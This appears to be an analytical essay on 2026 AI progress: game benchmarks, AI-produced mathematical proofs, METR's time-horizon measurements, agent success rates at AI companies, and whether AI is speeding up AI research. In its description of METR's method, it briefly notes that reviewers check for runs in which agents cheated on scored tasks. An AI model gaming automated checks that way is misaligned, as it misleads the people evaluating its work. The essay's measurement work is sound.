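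Astra's play also partly supports Chollet and Marcus, who recommend combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Astra wrote its own compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it built search programs and planners for individual games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to the combination they recommend, but a model built with the current paradigm put it together by itself, so the need for symbols is not an argument for a new paradigm.

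ARC Prize calls the result a step change, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most real-world problems, the games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal.

### Problems without a known answer

Research mathematics is a harder test of novelty than the older tests, because no one can train on the answer to an open problem. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned, with answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98%, or all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected version. The problems were new, but the people who wrote them knew the answers. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has also had access to many of the problems.

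Early attempts on open problems mostly failed. At the start of 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a Gemini system on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The other five, 0.7% of the 700, were apparently new results.

In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says an unreleased model produced the proof during routine evaluation, and reports ten more results from the summer.

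Mathematicians increasingly check results like these with Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step against the axioms of logic. The kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that this statement is the intended one. The kernel also does not check any accompanying proof in ordinary language.

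### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. About 10,000 copies of an internal model, working together, produced a proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean.

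People contributed at several points. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question and moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the system had solved a related problem. They also used OpenAI's Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

The mathematical strategy also came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns by stacking an infinite series of well-behaved flows. The external force this required was not smooth, and the agents found a way to make the force smooth.

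OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof uses a flow with an external force. Such a flow counts because two of the official problem's four versions, C and D, allow a smooth force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions whether it counts, but Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Anyone can run the Lean code, but it does not match OpenAI's written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5. A bound on pressure and the argument for it also differ. The mismatch does not invalidate the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They show only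 that the Lean check does not verify the written proof.

It is unclear whether the model had seen part of the answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been putting drafts on a closely related problem into Codex for months. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before it was public, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. But it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

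### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says they came from an internal frontier model. The manuscripts are better evidence of general mathematical ability than one famous proof, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that most results followed one fixed procedure, averaging three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each.

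*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the collection. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Another 27% of the 372 are special cases. The paper very roughly estimates the computation behind each result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about tenfold.

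Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, but by 10 October no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a low rate of known errors for frontier mathematics, though few people could have read much of the collection in four days. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

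OpenAI also says that a single agent solved nearly every problem from a single prompt. It published the prompts for only ten of the results. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

Three more claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI published the model's proofs of two but withheld the third, a 1,147-page argument about Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced before releasing the argument. Outsiders cannot assess the claim until then.

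### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

Outsiders have checked this proof more thoroughly than any of OpenAI's results. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Sutherland found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three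 standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

No one yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge says a machine-generated draft in ordinary language runs to more than 250,000 pages. By his account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. He says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

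Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a paper the same day claiming that a fluid can break down with no external force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but it depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported on the paper.

### Does success in mathematics show generality?

One of the two famous proofs extends the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the other adapts Stepanov's. A defender of Chollet could call this large-scale recombination, but human mathematicians also build on earlier methods. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If recombination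 can produce such a connection, we can no longer infer much about what models can't do from the claim that they "only recombine".

Chollet's point about efficiency holds up better. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, nearly 900 times the number of words a person hears by the age of 20. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa got most of the way to a solution with far fewer words.

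Generating many bad candidates is practical when an exact check can pick out the good ones, as it can with repeated attempts at a single problem. A business that received 4,000 strategies, about 240 of them good, would have no quick way to find the good ones.

Still, the October release suggests that success does not depend entirely on exact checking. Most of those results had no complete Lean proof, so OpenAI must have had other ways to pick out the good ones, and it had withdrawn only three by 10 October. If models can judge long arguments in ordinary language that well, some of that ability might carry over to fields such as law or theoretical physics. But mathematical prose is unusually precise, and an expert can eventually settle whether a proof is right.

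On the three-grade scale, the ability to solve new problems has been shown in real use for mathematics, though OpenAI itself supplied the success rate. It has been shown only in tests for unfamiliar games, and has not yet been shown for new problems with vague goals and answers that nobody can check quickly. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

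## Do test results carry over to real work?

Test results only partly carry over to real work. In tests, AI agents now complete software tasks that would take a person about a week. Inside OpenAI, they succeed at fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Part of this gap is because the two measurements count hours and failures differently. Success in real work is rising, but the best models still fall short of what at least one employer expects of its staff.

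### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known attempt to express test results in terms of human work is the time horizon. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

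1. Time people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Run the agent. It attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
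3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. Find the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

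The human times contain errors in both directions. As the blog emptysqua.re explains, the average leaves out people who gave up, got the answer wrong or ran past eight hours, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If a third person would have needed 12 hours for the two-hour task above, its true length would be 3.6 hours. But METR's workers start each task without any background, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

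Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences between the tests and real work that METR itself lists. A program scores every test task, no task involves working with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by a few automatic checks. These are good reasons not to read a horizon as how much of a working day AI can replace. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because success in real work has been rising along with the test results.

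### The tests are running out of hard tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. Its estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To make these estimates, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the collection.

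Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026. A revision in January added longer tasks, but METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May, METR began warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Timing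 several people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, so the lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, and the trend is more trustworthy than the exact value.

The update also tested judgement, and the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task can be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can. Models have therefore shown the ability to do a week's work only in tests, and mainly on tasks with a clear right answer.

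### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Applied to minutes instead of tokens, the constant error rate in the simplest version of LeCun's argument means that the chance of success halves with each additional length h:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that predicts 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The prediction is even less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. That implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes.

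These agents fail more short tasks than a constant risk predicts, given how many long ones they complete. One possible reason is that some tasks need a skill the agent lacks, however short they are. Suppose Opus 4.5 fails 16% of tasks for that reason and faces a constant risk per minute on the rest. With t in minutes, the formula

p(t) = 0.84 × 2^(−t/386)

gives both measured horizons. Two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two measurements, so this isn't evidence that the explanation is correct. It does show how fragile an 80% horizon can be. If the share of hopeless tasks rises from 16% to 19%, the 50% horizon falls only from 289 minutes to 269, but the 80% horizon falls from 27 minutes to 7. In real work, a vague request or a broken tool can make a task hopeless for any agent.

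The 50% and 80% horizons may also grow at different rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. In the comments, one reader said the 80% horizon seemed to have grown more slowly since OpenAI's reasoning model o3, while others suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% values.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks from its researchers, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

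OpenAI's November report gives rates for two task lengths in March and October. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with each placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons for real work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
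| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The first two rows are OpenAI's estimates, and the last two are calculated from them. The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% row is much less reliable because it depends on the curve having the same shape for tasks far shorter than those in the data.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents were thus better at explaining and reporting than at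 building software, which many of METR's tasks require. The building tasks may also have been longer, which could explain part of the difference.

OpenAI's September figures counted tasks as successes even when a person had stepped in. TechRadar describes the successes in the November figures as tasks that agents completed without human intervention, but if they were counted the same way as in September, agents working alone would have succeeded at fewer than 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

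Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the chart shows Google's agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks around nine minutes long.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses the companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimates what METR's test would have given, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, five extra points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are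 41 and 33 times their real-work figures.

Part of the gap may arise because the two sides base their time estimates on different kinds of workers. METR's workers are like new hires, whereas researchers at OpenAI know their own code. Naam accepts that an insider might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster. At that speed, METR's nine hours of work would take an insider less than one hour, and the gap would shrink to about threefold. This correction is valid only if OpenAI's time estimates assume an insider. If they assume a skilled outsider, as METR's do, most of the gap remains.

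The two sides also define failure differently. METR gives its agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions, while a researcher may ask for something vague, change the goal halfway or forget to mention a problem with the data. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such cases, and he says it makes little difference to his conclusions. But an 80% horizon can change severalfold when the share of hopeless tasks changes by a few percentage points, so 16 minutes could easily be 8 or 30. A comparison at 50% success would be less sensitive to that share.

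Changes in what researchers delegate, which OpenAI warned about, can make success rates overstate or understate the agents' progress. Suppose that in March researchers delegate only easy three-hour tasks, and the agents complete 40% of them. By October the agents complete 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of both. The overall success rate has risen only from 40% to 45%, although the agents have become much better at the easy tasks. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which tasks the agents do well and stop delegating the rest.

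Naam also claims that the gap is growing. If test horizons doubled every four months, they grew 3.4-fold between March and October. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's rates, the 50% horizon in real work grew 2.6-fold over the same period, and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. On these estimates, the gap widened by less than a third at 50% success but more than doubled at 80%. Naam's claim holds for the measure he chose, but that measure is the less reliable of the two.

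A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizons for real work and tests both doubled every four months, real work would stay about 20 months behind, which would delay forecasts based on test horizons but not overturn them. If the real-work horizon doubled every five months, it would take about 25 months to reach today's test level. At the 19-month doubling time implied for 80% success, it would take almost eight years. Because the delay depends so heavily on the growth rate, the next year or two of company data will matter more than the present size of the gap.

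### Do people finish sooner with AI?

An agent that often fails can still save its user time if its results are quick enough to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that takes three hours by hand, the agent has a 46% chance of completing it, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent fails. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of about 29%. If checking takes two hours, the average is 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand from the start.

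METR tested this in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers did not notice the slowdown. They overestimated AI's benefit by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR's later survey of technical workers.

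That result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no effect and a slight slowdown.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

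Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but doesn't help with the others. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 40% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 13%. METR thinks the second trial probably understates the true benefit for this reason, though it can't tell by how much.

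Giving everyone the same task avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task's goal was also easy to check by timing the script.

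Without better trials, much of the evidence on current tools comes from surveys. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. But the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but add little value because nobody needed it. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

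### From parts of a job to finished work

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported strong results on tests that imitate professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. OpenAI also says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on a legal test that gives a zero for an invented citation or other serious error.

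How a test gives credit affects what such scores mean for an employer. The lead on Agents' Last Exam is for partial credit, so a model can score well by completing most of each assignment. An investment memo with nine of ten figures right might earn 90%, but someone still has to find the wrong one before a client sees it. On another test, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts. It got more than a third wrong at least once, and an analyst with that record would need someone to check every answer.

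In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. One research organisation can't represent every office, but Epoch's work of gathering data, analysing it and writing up the results is close to what language models do best.

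## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check how METR concluded that AI was the main cause, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence. The speed-up comes mainly from people doing research faster with AI's help, which is weak evidence that AI could invent a new paradigm.

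The companies' predicted dates for AGI depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. They expect automated research to supply whatever today's methods lack, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. No one has found such a method yet, which matters little if agents can find it. But the gap will remain if agents can only make familiar kinds of training cheaper.

### From lines of code to faster progress

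Public discussion often confuses three quantities, which differ widely at Anthropic:

| Quantity | Figure for autumn 2026 | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of a person's work | About 12 times | Staff, in informal polls |
| Speed-up of overall progress | About 2 times | METR |

AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making anyone faster. If an engineer used to spend a day writing a program and now spends a day checking one that Claude wrote, Claude's share of the code has gone from 0% to 100%, but the engineer has saved no time.

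The amount of code developers produce is a more informative measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. The company thought the true figure was a bit lower.

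Coding is also only part of research. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the overall speedup, S, is about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, S would be only 2, because the other half would take as long as before.

In July, METR (2026) reached a higher figure from the same inputs. It estimated that if coding had taken half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would make them 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. The figure can exceed 2 because METR didn't assume that every project needs a fixed amount of code. A researcher who can quickly build eight versions of an experiment may not need to spend a week deciding which one to build, so extra code replaces some of the thinking. The other standard economic models METR tried all gave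 more than 2 as well. But METR assumed that each line was as useful as before. If half of the new total is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the same formula gives 2.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that speeding up researchers doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor either. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. In her simplest model, researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so the discovery of better methods speeds up by only the square root of the researchers' speed-up, or about 1.7 for a speed-up of 2.83. If better methods account for half of all progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, eight times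 as much code makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR to examine its records from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, training and spending data, records of code, and about 15 interviews. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

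The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated the overall speed-up on well-specified tasks at about twofold, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

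The estimate depends partly on three models that the public can't use, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model had been 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed much of the acceleration.

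METR's estimate also depends on its choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists as one way it might have overestimated the speed-up. The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. If the normal earlier rate was really 20, progress is only about 1.45 times as fast.

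The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who redrew METR's chart found that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before (dprkay, 2026). On that reading, part of the gain came from moving to a bigger model, which a company can't do every few months. But growth stayed faster after the jump, so the jump alone would not explain the data.

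AECI may be a better guide than Epoch's public index to whether AI can improve AI. Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while the public index depends more on mathematics at the top end, and he thinks coding matters more here. But AECI's tasks are easy to verify, so it may not measure exactly what matters for research. METR is less certain how much progress has sped up on vaguer tasks.

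### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI adds 80% of the old rate and everything else adds 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part when it began in late 2025.

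Besides training compute, a company can hire more researchers, pay for better data or run more experiments, and Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's argument that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Steady growth in spending can't explain the acceleration either, since spending was also growing before October 2025. But a large breakthrough could have kept producing gains for a year. Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, so a better method can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

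Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation for the speed-up. Their agreement let Anthropic delete any non-public information and let METR disclose that it had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic cut more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

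His reason is plausible, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing all of its evidence. Seeing the rest might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

Staff estimates are the weakest remaining evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer response options and report other kinds of evidence.

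Cotra nevertheless arrives at a similar number by working backwards from METR's estimate. For overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 times, which in her model requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

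Her answer depends heavily on the weight given to researchers' work relative to experiments. A threefold speed-up in methods requires researchers to be only about 5 times as fast if their work has a weight of 70% instead of 50%, but 39 times as fast if it has a weight of 30%. The figure of 10 is also hard to accept without better evidence because an outside estimate is much lower. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of these figures is badly wrong.

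### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's published estimates were more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In September, Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed only a speed-up of at least 1.5, not a sustained doubling.

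Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a threshold. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development much more closely. Just before METR's report appeared, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

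The company therefore has conflicting incentives. A high estimate may impress investors before a stock-market launch, but it also brings expensive safety duties and alarms the public.

Another Anthropic measure is the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision. A September post on measuring the pace of AI development put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the ratings may share the models' blind spots. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the work Claude led took no human time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with much of the work it doesn't lead, so the total effect could be larger.

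OpenAI's "research intern" claim is about what AI can do, not how much it speeds up research. An agent can complete a task that would take a person several hours and still save little time if someone has to step in to fix its work, as often happened at OpenAI. OpenAI has also given AI less credit than METR gives it at Anthropic. Pachocki attributed only a smaller part of the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to automation. He was describing one measure, and METR was describing a different company, so both accounts could be right.

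### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI doubles the speed of research, progress may not keep accelerating, because improvements get harder as the easier ideas are used up. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each equal improvement takes 1.3 times as much work as the last. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.3/1.5, or 10.4 months, and the one after that takes 9.0. If each improvement instead takes 1.7 times as much work, the intervals grow to 13.6 and 15.4 months, even though every model speeds up research.

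Nobody has measured both of these numbers well enough to know which case applies. AECI scores since October 2025 fit a steeper straight line than earlier scores, so they show that progress became faster but not that it is still accelerating. METR notes evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently. Cotra adds that even steady progress already requires increasing help from AI, because ideas get harder to find and Anthropic can't hire much faster than before.

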